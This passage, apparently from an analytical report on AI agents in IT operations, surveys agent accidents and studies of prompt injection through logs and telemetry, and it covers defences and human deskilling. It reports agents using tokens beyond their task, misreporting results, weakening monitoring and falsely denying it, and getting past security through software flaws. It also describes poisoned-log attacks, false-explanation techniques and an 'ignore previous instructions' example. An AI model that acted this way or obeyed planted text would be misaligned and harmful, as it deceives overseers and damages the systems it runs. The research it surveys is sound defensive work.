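Inherited permissions made two of the accidents worse. Kiro received all of its operator's permissions. The agent at PocketOS used a token that nobody had given it for the task, and an inventory of the permissions PocketOS had given the agent would not have included that token. People often have far more access than they need and cause no trouble, because it never occurs to them to use most of it. An agent searching for any way to finish its task may try more of it.

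After taking a wrong action, an agent can also report the result incorrectly. The obvious danger is a false report of success, as when an agent restarts the shop's payment program, sees the alert clear and wrongly records the incident as resolved. At Replit, the agent instead reported that a loss was permanent when it was not. According to ABC News, OpenAI said in October 2026 that some of its agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the software monitoring them, and that one had then falsely denied doing so.

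An agent can also ignore an instruction because of a bug in the software around the model. Crane cites an earlier Cursor incident, in December 2025, in which a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING" and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team attributed this to a critical bug in the software that was supposed to restrict the agent. Programmers can fix such a bug without changing the model.

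### Why the incident counts say little

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* presents 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Cyera sells software for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in the problem looking large. The cases may all be real. The difficulty is that a count says nothing about how often agents cause damage unless it comes with the number of times they acted:

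$$\text{accident rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions}}{\text{all actions}}.$$

Cyera's 188 cases don't show the rate of incidents per action, either for agents or for engineers who do the same work. If the cases came from a million agent actions, the rate would be about one in 5,300. If they came from a billion, it would be about one in 5.3 million. Before giving an agent access to a database, a manager would want to know which of these is closer and what the rate is for engineers.

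The number of accidents is uncertain too. Companies have little reason to publicise an accident that no customer noticed, and the Kiro case became public only because employees talked to a newspaper. But a dramatic story spreads widely and is easy to count more than once. AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page avoids this by listing the news reports about Replit's deletion under a single incident. Sutter, in *Poll*, says that people across several industries regularly report agents that deleted production data or acted when told not to. This suggests that the published cases are not isolated, but people who have had a bad experience are more likely to mention it.

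Entries can also preserve early mistakes. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents whose summaries are AI-generated. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists a 30-hour outage, the loss of all backups and significant data loss. But the 30 hours Crane reported were the time since the deletion, and by then PocketOS's customers were working again from the old copy. Railway later recovered the rest of the data. A researcher who added up such entries would record a temporary loss as permanent.

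### The outages of November 2026

The wider claim is that AI is already making the internet less reliable. Many people came to believe this in November 2026, when several large organisations had outages within a few days. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reports that online speculation quickly turned to AI agents. Markwayne Mullin, the US homeland security secretary, also suggested that AI systems that write and change code could be contributing to the outages.

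The organisations gave more ordinary explanations:

| Organisation | What happened | Cause it gave |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, 12 November | Email and other services failed for nearly a day | A hidden software defect, high traffic and reduced server capacity |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), 13 November | The longest nationwide halt to departing flights since 2001 | A newly installed router flooded the network |
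| JPMorgan Chase, 16 November | Some customers struggled to use banking services | An internal software bug |
| United Airlines, 16 November | Applications for pilots failed for about 30 minutes | An unspecified technology problem |

A classified network at the National Security Agency also failed on 17 November, and officials gave no cause. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that US officials examined the outages and ruled out cyberattacks.

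#### How Microsoft's email failed

In its post-incident report of 20 November, Microsoft (2026) said the defect was in Windows but affected only a configuration that Exchange Online, its email service, uses on its gateway servers. Under heavy load, the defect made those servers stop responding. On 12 November, planned maintenance had taken some capacity out of service, traffic from Microsoft's Teams chat program had moved to the same gateways, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three at once. When servers stopped responding, the service automatically redistributed traffic.

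Redistributing load after a server fails can spread the failure. Suppose, for example, that ten servers each run at 70% of capacity. If two are out for maintenance, the other eight run at 87.5%. If one of those fails, the remaining seven run at 100%, and the next failure overloads the other six. Redistributing the load is the correct response to each loss, and the programs that do it don't need to be intelligent.

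*Microsoft 365 outage* (Kelly, 2026) reports that a Microsoft executive called this a cascading failure, and that Microsoft had encountered one of the bugs before. This cascading failure resembles the overloads in SREGym that no agent could explain.

#### How a router stopped flights

The FAA's outage began at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. FAA administrator Bryan Bedford told a congressional committee that a faulty fibre line and a forced router installation together caused a cascading failure, according to Aero Crew News' *FAA Chief Details How Arkansas Router Installation Triggered Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026). Scripps News' *Contractor reveals what triggered nationwide FAA ground stop* (2026) adds that incompatible routers flooded the network with messages, which the FAA says destabilised older equipment.

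Accounts differ on how many flights were cancelled. Deutscher gives more than 12,000, while Richardson (2026), in *FAA halting installation of new routers after communications failure*, gives nearly 20,000. None of these accounts mentions an AI agent. A physical line, a piece of hardware and a decision to go ahead with an installation are enough to explain what happened.

#### Was it an unusual week?

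Downdetector, a website where people report problems with online services, received nearly 6 million reports from the United States in the seven days to 16 November. Walker notes that this was the highest weekly total in a year. But there were only three major outages in the preceding 30 days, compared with the usual five.

These figures are compatible because they measure different things. The number of reports depends on how many people an outage affects and how much they hear about it. By Deutscher's figures, 450 million people lost access to their email in the Microsoft outage, so it could produce more reports than dozens of smaller ones.

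Outages also cluster by chance. If major outages happen independently, at an average of five every 30 days, the average for one week is $\lambda = 5 \times 7/30 \approx 1.17$. The probability of three or more in a given week is then

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right) \approx 0.11.$$

That is about one week in nine, or almost six weeks a year. So even if all three of the month's major outages fell in the same week, they would not need a common cause. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, told Walker that people see patterns "regardless of whether they're there".

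The calculation cannot rule out a gradual effect of AI. If agents raised the number of major outages from five a month to six, one month of data would be far too little to show the increase.

### Cascades and missing safeguards

Liz Fong-Jones, a technical fellow at the software company Honeycomb, told Walker that the outages had very little in common and were cascading failures of a decades-old kind. Fong-Jones compares them to a broken traffic light. Cars back up at one junction, drivers turn into the surrounding streets, and soon the whole area is stuck. In Fong-Jones's view, this has "nothing to do with shipping code with AI".

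The published causes mostly support this. Microsoft and the FAA both describe failures that spread through overload, and neither outage needed an agent to start or continue. But knowing how a failure spread doesn't tell us how the first defect got there. A person or a coding agent could have written the bug at JPMorgan Chase, and customers would have seen the same outage.

David Woods, an emeritus professor of systems engineering at Ohio State University, worries more about what should have stopped these failures. He told Walker that organisations are pushing complex systems to run faster and cheaper while "cutting out the cross checks", tests and safeguards. Woods can be right even if Fong-Jones is right about the mechanism. In the example with ten servers, a company that keeps only eight to save money faces the same kinds of failure as before, but without the spare capacity that would have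 absorbed one.

AI could reduce these margins without running any infrastructure. Deutscher explains that AI models have found thousands of software vulnerabilities in recent months, so administrators must install more patches with less time to prepare each one. Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, said the authorities attribute the outages to this patching, which companies are doing "on much larger scale" than before. Walker adds that AI helps engineers write code faster than others can review it.

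This explanation is plausible but fits the known details only loosely. The FAA was installing a router. Microsoft's planned maintenance may have included security patches, but it was one of three conditions, and the defect would have been dangerous under any heavy load. To support Clayton's explanation, an organisation would have to show that a particular patch, installed in a hurry, caused its outage.

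There is some evidence that people skip checks on AI's work. TechTarget cites a survey of 1,100 developers by SonarSource, which sells code-checking software. In it, 96% did not fully trust AI-generated code to work correctly, but only 48% always checked it before adding it to a project. The gap is worrying, but without a figure for code written by colleagues, or for the years before AI, it doesn't show that developers check less than they used to.

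## How can an attacker turn an operations agent against the system it runs?

The agents at PocketOS and Replit did damage that nobody intended, but an attacker could try to cause the same kind of mistake on purpose. Operations agents are unusually easy for an attacker to reach because they spend much of their time reading telemetry, part of which outsiders can write.

### How an outsider's words reach the agent

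When a program fails, its error log often records the input it could not handle. If somebody tries to log in to the shoe shop with a username that doesn't exist, the log records the failed login and the username. Engineers want this detail because unusual input may have caused the error. But a visitor can type anything into a username box, including a whole sentence.

A script that counts failed logins ignores an instruction that an attacker has written into the log, and an engineer who saw it would probably wonder why it was there. A language model may follow it. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026), a paper on investigating break-ins, lists parts of cloud logs that outsiders choose, such as the names of stored files and the text a browser sends to identify itself. The paper treats any log that a language model reads as untrusted input.

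Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in data that a language model will read during its normal work. An attacker who hides them in a web page or document has to hope that the model will open it. Logs remove that obstacle because, as Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, a system logs an attacker's traffic by design. Even a request that a firewall stops can be logged as blocked. An attacker can also influence when the agent reads the logs, because a burst of errors may set off the alert that starts it.

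### Open commands and false explanations

The planted text can be an open command or a false explanation. An open command tells the model to abandon its instructions and do something else. A false explanation does not change the agent's task, but it misidentifies the cause of the errors and recommends a repair that would harm the system. At the shoe shop, it might attribute the errors to the current payment program and recommend an older version with a known security hole. The agent could install that version and record the incident as resolved.

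False explanations are harder to recognise because genuine error messages sometimes suggest a remedy too. An agent that ignored every such suggestion would be worse at its job.

Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested both forms in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They assumed a weak attacker who can use the target's public website but has no special access or inside knowledge. The attacker also doesn't know which model the agent uses or whether a person checks its repairs.

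Pasquini and colleagues attacked a social network, an online shop and a hotel-booking system, all built for testing. They tested each system with two agent designs and two models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Each attack aimed to make the agent choose one of three harmful repairs: installing software from a source the attacker controlled, returning to a version with a known flaw, or weakening a security setting. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. They counted an attack as successful if another language model classified the agent's final choice of repair as matching the attacker's.

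The false explanations succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials. The hotel system was the hardest target, at 82%, because outsiders could insert text only into the web addresses in its traces, where formatting garbled it. The attacks succeeded less often against the newer model, GPT-4.1 (84%), than against GPT-4o (96%).

Getting the agent to roll software back to a vulnerable version worked most often, with a 93% success rate. Pasquini and colleagues suggest this was because it looked most like an ordinary repair. This is a problem for defenders because a rollback is the standard fix for a faulty release and one of the first things a company might let an agent do on its own.

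Ten well-known kinds of open command all failed when used in place of the false explanations in the setup that had been easiest to attack. The agent identified the text as malicious in just over half of these runs and ignored it in most of the others.

Two other studies found a similar pattern. Pandey and Bhujang used GPT-4o mini as a security analyst and asked it to label log entries from attacks. It never labeled an attack harmless in response to an open command, but it did so 68% of the time in response to a false claim of authority, such as an entry that appeared to carry an administrator's approval. *NetInjectBench* (Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues, 2026) gave network-repair tasks to three small open models. They followed both open commands and disguised ones, but were more vulnerable to the disguised ones.

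| Study | Models | Success of open commands | Success of false explanations or false authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pasquini and colleagues | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 0% (GPT-4o only) | 90% |
| Pandey and Bhujang | GPT-4o mini | 0% | 68% |
| Shayoni and colleagues | Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters | 67.5% | 97.5% |

The studies define success differently, so results can be compared only within each row. A company that tested its agent with the "ignore previous instructions" text could conclude that the agent was safe when it had ruled out only the weaker attack.

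### Agents that only advise

Pandey and Bhujang's analyst had no tools, but attackers could still mislead the people who relied on it. When the model had to summarise an entry, text that imitated the end of the log and then gave a reassuring verdict succeeded in 96% of cases. The summaries usually left out the attack or played it down. In one, the model described an obvious attempt to break into a database as routine traffic.

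An approval step might not catch a false explanation either. In Pasquini and colleagues' tests, the agents often added correct details to the attacker's story. One agent looked up the web server's exact version, which was not in the planted text, and included it in the diagnosis. An engineer who checked that detail would find it accurate.

Pasquini and colleagues think this makes the harmful repair more convincing to a reviewer, which is plausible, but they did not test it on engineers. A reviewer would be more likely to catch the problem if the agent recorded the source of each fact, as Zhao and colleagues recommend. The reviewer could then see that the whole theory about the web server came from something a visitor had typed.

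### How much depends on the model

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) compared eight models in April. Each model investigated problems in cloud logs, error reports and similar records. Of these records, 32 contained a planted repair command, and each model was tested five times on each of them, for 160 trials per model. The test software intercepted any commands the models issued, so nothing changed.

Shah counted how often a model's first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. Shah also gave the models ten harmless records, including reports of resolved incidents that listed the commands engineers had already run.

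| Model | Ran the planted command when allowed to make repairs | Ran it when told not to make repairs | Ran a dangerous command on harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
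| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When told not to make repairs, most models ran the planted command in zero or close to zero trials, but Llama still ran it in 30%. The instruction also means that the agent no longer repairs anything. A company willing to give up those repairs would do better to remove the agent's write access than to rely on the instruction.

Counting only planted commands that were run word for word also misses some of the harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command, but it ran other dangerous commands in 19.4% of the attack trials and in none of the 50 trials with harmless records, so the planted text seems to have influenced it. Claude Opus 4.6 ran other dangerous commands in 15.6% of the attack trials and 18% of the trials with harmless records, so most of them may have had little to do with the attack.

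Recognising an attack did not always prevent damage. Sonnet flagged the planted text in 72% of trials, but in some of those it still ran a dangerous command. Gemini 2.5 Pro once noticed that a planted command was suspicious, removed the part that would have sent data to an outsider, and ran the rest, which would have changed a setting in the live system.

Llama's 44% on harmless records may be the most worrying number in the table, because it involves no attacker. If the shop's agent reads last month's incident report and reruns the commands in it, it could roll back a working payment program. Shah identified dangerous commands by matching text patterns and did not validate them, so some may have been less harmful than the label suggests.

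### Attacks through commercial tools

These experiments used research systems, but in August 2026 the security company Tenet demonstrated similar attacks on commercial tools at the hacker conference DEF CON. SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad* describes how one of them worked. Cloudflare's firewall blocked a malicious request and recorded it word for word, including the text the attacker had planted in it. When an analyst asked an agent to review the blocked requests, the agent treated the planted text as a finding. It then changed the DNS settings to point the company's domain to the attacker, and reported the issue as resolved.

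According to SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections*, this worked 90% of the time against Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, the model that never ran a planted command in Shah's test. Both results can be right because the tests differed. Tenet designed its text for one target, and in a separate lab test it used one AI session to refine an attack until another session accepted it. Shah used the same 32 planted commands for every model and counted only exact matches. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist an attacker who can keep revising the text.

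Tenet sells protection against such attacks, and some coverage overstates how many companies are exposed. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* opens by calling half of the Fortune 500 vulnerable. That claim is based on 42% of those companies using Cloudflare and 48% using Datadog, a telemetry service. But a company is exposed only if it also lets an agent read the records and act on them. SC Media reports that Tenet found at least 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup, six of them in the Fortune 500.

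Tenet also passed an attack from one agent to another. Sentry, a service that collects software errors, has an agent for analysing them. That agent read a fake error report and presented the attacker's remedy as its own conclusion. A coding agent relied on that conclusion and ran the attacker's code.

Read-only access offers less protection when a customer connects AWS's operations agent to a coding agent. The operations agent cannot carry out a harmful instruction itself, but it can pass the instruction to the coding agent, which can, without showing that it came from an attacker.

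Sentry's response to an earlier version of the attack shows why suppliers struggle to fix this. Deeba reports in *Agentjacking* that Sentry blocked the specific text Tenet had used in its test. An attacker could get around this block by using different words. Sentry cannot refuse all error reports that contain text, because developers need that text.

### The tampered Amazon Q extension

An attacker who can change the agent's own software can turn it against the system without using telemetry. In July 2025, somebody tampered with the Visual Studio Code extension for Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant. Visual Studio Code is a code editor.

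AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that a GitHub token in the extension's build system had inappropriate permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and an automatic process included that code in version 1.84.0, which AWS distributed to customers. AWS later revoked the token, withdrew the version and published a clean one.

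JFrog's *Amazon Q VS Code Extension Compromised with Malicious Code* (2025) reports that the added code was meant to start Amazon's AI tool on the developer's machine and ask it for commands to wipe both the machine and the developer's cloud resources. AWS found that a syntax error stopped the code from running, so no customer lost anything.

The incident is more serious than its result suggests, because that result depended on the attacker's typing mistake rather than on a safeguard. One token in AWS's build system gave the attacker a route to every machine that installed the release. The attacker also did not need to steal each customer's cloud password, because the AI tool could have used whatever access the developer had already set up.

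### Why an agent's credentials are a concentrated target

An operations agent needs to read the telemetry of every program in the shoe shop to diagnose faults. To repair them, it may also need permission to restart machines, change the network and edit the code repository. An attacker who takes over the agent gets all of its access, whereas one who breaks into the catalogue program normally gets only that program's access.

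Senior engineers have similarly concentrated access, but unlike them, the agent spends all day following up on text that strangers have written.

The attacker can exploit this access by stealing the credentials or by getting the agent to use them. A flaw in Amazon Q's plugins shows how theft could work. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026), opening a malicious software project could make the plugin run commands from the project's files. SC Media reports that these commands could have copied active cloud credentials. It says they could run without the user's consent, while AWS says the user first had to mark the project as trusted. This was an ordinary software flaw that AWS could patch, but it was dangerous because the commands could reach the credentials.

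Misuse is harder to patch because the attacker never needs to see a password. *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes how text hidden in Microsoft's service for managing software projects could lead a coding agent to retrieve sensitive data with the developer's own permissions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, such an attack gives defenders nothing to flag because the agent uses legitimately granted access.

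Short-lived credentials, such as the ones AWS issues for each approved operation, protect mainly against theft. A thief who copies one may have only minutes to use it and can perform only the approved operation. If the agent has persuaded an engineer to approve a harmful repair, the temporary credential will still allow the agent to carry it out.

### What filters miss

The simplest defence is a filter that scans text for signs of an attack before the model reads it. Shah ran three such filters on the 32 planted commands. Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield caught one, Google's Model Armor caught none, and an open-source filter caught one but also flagged a harmless record. Amazon's filter did not inspect the results that an agent's tools return.

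The filters detected the same commands when Shah removed the surrounding log format. Shah's explanation is that the filters' makers trained them on undisguised commands, and that timestamps, program names and references to repair manuals make a planted command look like normal operational text.

Pasquini and colleagues got similar results when they tested filters on false explanations. Two filters, including Microsoft's, missed all of them, and a third caught 15%. None of the three raised a false alarm, so they did not deprive the agent of useful information. But they protect so little that a company would be unwise to give an agent more authority because it has a filter.

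### How AIOpsShield cleans telemetry

Pasquini and colleagues built a different defence, AIOpsShield, which doesn't need to recognise an attack. It relies on the fixed structure of most telemetry. In a log entry about a failed login, for example, the shop's programmers wrote every word except the username and a few other details, so the defender can work out in advance where an outsider's words will appear.

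Before the agent goes into service, AIOpsShield sends a unique marker through all the public inputs it can find, then searches the telemetry for that marker. It builds a template for each kind of entry that contains the marker. During an incident, it uses these templates to replace the outsider's text with a neutral label before the agent reads the entry. For example, the agent might see that "User#12" is not registered, instead of seeing the name the visitor typed. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still tell that one username caused 500 errors.

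When Pasquini and colleagues repeated their attacks with AIOpsShield in place, none succeeded. They also tested the agent on 12 ordinary tasks without an attacker, running each three times with the shield and three times without it. The agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the shield and 18 of 36 without it.

This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than it seems about how much the shield hinders the agent. The agent never solved five of the 12 tasks in either condition, so those tasks could not reveal any harm. The faults were wrong network settings and a missing database user, and an agent can diagnose both without seeing anything a customer typed. If the shop's checkout crashed whenever a surname contained an apostrophe, the shield would hide the most useful clue from the agent, though engineers could still find it in the original log.

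The shield can still miss an input that nobody tested or an entry with no regular structure. A new release may add log messages that have no template, so the shop would have to repeat the setup. Pasquini and colleagues acknowledge that the shield cannot stop an attacker who poisons another source the agent reads or tampers with its tools, as in the Amazon Q case. They also did not test attackers who knew about the shield and tried to get around it.

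### Checking the action instead of the text

Another approach is to let the model read anything but restrict what it can do afterwards. Shayoni and colleagues compared several defences on 80 attack scenarios with three models, for 240 trials. They also included ten scenarios with a legitimate, approved change to check whether each of the main defences would allow it.

| Defence | Unsafe actions under attack | Approved changes carried out |
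|---|---|---|
| None | 82.5% | 100% |
| Telling the model that the text is untrusted | 25.6% | 100% |
| Also marking where the untrusted text begins and ends | 18.3% | Not tested |
| Asking the same model to check the action without seeing the text | 10.0% | Not tested |
| Blocking all configuration changes | 5.0% | 0% |
| Checking each change against an approval record | 0% | 100% |

Warnings helped some models much more than others. The same warning reduced unsafe actions to 3.8% for Llama 3.1 but only to 63.8% for Qwen 2.5. A company could lose most of this protection just by changing its model.

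Blocking all configuration changes stopped most attacks, but it also stopped every legitimate change. The 5% of attacks it didn't stop were presumably requests for confidential network maps, since reading those was the other action that could count as unsafe.

The last defence is a simple program outside the model. It allows a change only if a separate record shows that somebody approved that exact change, for that device, at that time. A false approval in a log or ticket has no effect because the program doesn't use those sources. If attackers cannot edit the approval record, as Shayoni and colleagues assumed, this design almost guarantees the perfect score.

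The 100% in the right-hand column doesn't reflect how the gate can delay incident response, because all ten legitimate changes already had an approval on file. If the shop's payment program failed at 2 a.m., no approval would be on file, and the gate would make the agent collect more logs or open a ticket. The shop could save time by approving rollbacks in advance, but it would have to exclude old versions with known security holes. Otherwise, an attacker could use a false explanation to get the agent to roll back to one of those versions, and the gate would allow it.

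Limits outside the model can keep its mistakes from becoming breaches. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) made a customer's note appear in the failure message of a software test and had an agent read the message. One of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, but the restrictions around the agent held and there was no breach.

### Do newer models resist these attacks?

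Most published experiments on telemetry use models that are now old. GPT-4o is from 2024 and GPT-4.1 is from 2025, and the strongest models in Shah's test came out in early 2026. Both Shah and Shayoni et al. also used simulated tools that accepted commands without carrying them out. A production agent may have narrower tools, which would reduce the harm, or connections to other agents, which could increase it.

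Developers have made progress against prompt injection in general. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's safety report for the next version, finds further improvement. It also finds that Mythos 5.1 is relatively weak at rejecting claims of authorisation it cannot verify. This finding is about the model's general behaviour, not its handling of telemetry, but false authority was the most effective way to get GPT-4o mini to label attacks harmless.

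The resistance isn't complete. Reco describes a test in which Claude Fable 5 followed an instruction hidden in a sales record, although its own instructions told it to treat such records only as data. This is a single case from a company that sells security software, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

A model's resistance to attack also depends on where it works and how many attempts the attacker gets. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, without extra safeguards, the attacker succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% within 200. Extra safeguards reduced the success rate within 200 attempts only to 57.1%.

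If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

If each attempt independently had a 17.8% chance of success, ten attempts would give an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding at least once. The actual rate was lower than that even after 200 attempts, so the attempts were not independent, and the model probably resisted some attacks however often the attacker tried.

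Repeating an attack through telemetry can still help an attacker, because sending another request takes almost no effort. In Shah's test, none of the 160 attempts against Sonnet 4.6 succeeded, which is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 2.3%. At that rate, 30 independent attempts would give the attacker an even chance of succeeding at least once. Each attempt would also leave an entry in the shop's logs, which an engineer could find if engineers still read them.

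## Could an organisation still run its systems if the agent failed or was withdrawn?

A company depends on an agent to the extent that doing without it would be expensive and cause delays, regardless of how much anyone uses it. Engineers may read fewer logs once an agent reads them first, but this alone doesn't make the company dependent on it.

How often an organisation uses an agent does not show how much it depends on it. Suppose the shoe shop's agent investigates every alert, but the engineers could do the same work with an extra half hour per incident. The shop hardly depends on the agent. Another shop might use its agent only twice a year, to move its orders database to new machines. That shop depends heavily on its agent if the engineer who understood the procedure has left and a successor would need three weeks to work it out.

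When an agent disappears, the loss is roughly

$$L = c\,t + s,$$

where $t$ is the time until someone or something else can do the agent's work, $c$ is the average extra cost per hour during that time, and $s$ is the one-off cost of the replacement. Usage figures, such as Neon's count of databases that agents create, reveal none of these. The loss is also easy to underestimate, because $c$ can stay near zero for weeks until an incident occurs.

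### Who should respond first?

Engineers are the obvious replacement for an agent that fails or is withdrawn, provided they can still do the work. In *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, Tane (2026) argues that they should stop doing most of it. Tane is building a product for this, called Polylane.

Tane thinks companies have designed on-call work around the scarcity of human attention. They set alert thresholds high because every alert may wake an engineer. Coding agents also produce changes faster than people can investigate the resulting faults. If an agent did the first investigation, an extra alert would take almost none of an engineer's time, and a company could watch for much weaker signals. In the shop's payment incident, such an agent might have noticed the rising memory use ten minutes after the release, about fifty minutes before the memory filled up.

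Tane's agent would test several explanations at once, close false alarms and give its reasons, and either fix the fault or prepare a change for an engineer to approve. It would page a person only for something "genuinely novel", after collecting the evidence.

Tane suggests a two-week trial in which a team gives an agent read access, has it investigate the alert that fires most often, and counts how often the engineers reach a conclusion that the agent did not. The trial is easy to run and safe, but it is a weak test. The most frequent alert is usually a false alarm, so an agent that always answered "false alarm" would do well. The engineers would also see the agent's answer before forming their own. And two weeks of a familiar alert can't show what the agent would do in an unfamiliar outage.

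Hochstein worries about that unfamiliar outage. He expects agents to handle many incidents successfully but eventually to meet a complex one they can't fix. They may then keep trying to repair it instead of paging anyone, and make the problem worse before people get involved. The engineers would then have to understand the original fault and everything the agents did about it, possibly while the agents are still making changes.

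Tane and Hochstein disagree mainly about whether an agent can recognise when a problem is beyond its ability. The evidence from SRE-Marathon favours Hochstein, since ReAct with Kimi K2.5 spent almost all its actions on faults that it never repaired, although that was a weak model under extreme conditions. Ordinary automation has also required human intervention, as in the DynamoDB outage, when AWS's engineers had to switch off an automatic response that kept removing working capacity.

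Hochstein doubts that better models will solve this. At a security conference, OpenAI described agents that had used previously unknown software flaws to get past internal security and finish their work. A colleague who did that would seem unreasonable, and Hochstein expects more capable agents to become harder to predict. This is still a prediction, because Hochstein gives no example of an operations agent causing this kind of outage.

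Both of them could be right about the same company. In this invented example, the shop has 50 incidents a year, and two of them are hard:

| | Without the agent | With the agent |
|---|---|---|
| 48 ordinary incidents | 1 hour each | 20 minutes each |
| 2 hard incidents | 4 hours each | 12 hours each |
| Total downtime | 56 hours | 40 hours |
| Longest outage | 4 hours | 12 hours |

The agent cuts total downtime by 16 hours a year but makes the longest outage three times as long. The hard incidents would have to last 20 hours each before total downtime matched the total without the agent. The shop might still prefer to run without the agent if a 12-hour outage during its biggest sale would ruin the year.

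### Bainbridge's ironies

In both accounts, people still handle the hardest incidents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) uses examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits to explain why they may be badly prepared to do so. Designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to people. The remaining tasks tend to be difficult, and people no longer do the routine work that used to prepare them.

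Experienced operators lose skills they no longer use. Their successors may never gain them, because these skills develop through practice and feedback, and classroom lessons are a poor substitute. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time depended on the skills of former manual operators.

Even a skilled operator needs to know what the system is currently doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An engineer woken by an agent at 2 a.m. has no such time to prepare, and taking half an hour would use more than twice the 13 minutes of downtime allowed for the quarter.

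Asking an engineer to watch the agent all night would not work. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on something for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens. Automation can also hide a developing fault by compensating for it, as the agent would by restarting the payment program every hour.

Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most training for its operators. If the shop's five engineers handle all 50 incidents by hand, each gets about ten a year. If the agent leaves them only the two hard ones, each gets one every two and a half years, and a better agent would give them even less practice.

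### Studies of doctors and programmers

Bainbridge's argument is plausible, but experiments are needed to show how quickly people lose a skill. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies the argument to AI agents and collects studies in which AI users lost skill or vigilance. The best-known evidence of such losses comes from medicine and is disputed.

Some hospitals use software that marks suspicious growths on the doctor's screen during a colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced it. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, they compared 1,443 examinations that the doctors did without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of the examinations before the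 introduction and 22.4% of those after.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists the published objections to the study. The patients in the before and after groups differed in ways that affect detection, and the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The number of adenomas found per examination also did not fall significantly, although a fall would be expected if the doctors had become worse at finding them.

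Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. The doctors worked first without the software, then with it, and then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more:

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
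|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the removal than before the software arrived. This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. The data are compatible with the experienced doctors' rate having fallen as low as about 23% or risen as high as about 31%, so the trial could have missed a loss almost as large as the one in Poland.

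In both studies, the doctor still did the whole examination while the software pointed things out. That resembles an L1 agent, which only advises. Neither study can show what happens to engineers who hand over whole incidents to an L4 agent, though they would probably lose more skill.

A study of programmers comes closer to operations work. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 developers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with a code library new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete answer. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

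The developers with the assistant averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic reports that the gap was largest on questions about debugging, the part of programming most like diagnosing an incident.

Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Developers who had it write code and then made sure they understood the result averaged 86%, while those who repeatedly asked it to find and fix errors averaged 24%. But the groups were small, with about 26 people spread across six patterns of use. The developers also chose how to use the assistant, so the careful ones may have been better programmers to begin with.

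Shen and Tamkin tested whether people acquire a new skill, so their result is relevant to engineers who join a company after it starts using an agent. It is weak evidence about engineers who already have the skills. Participants also took the quiz straight after a short task, so the result can't show how a year of work with an agent would affect engineers' skills.

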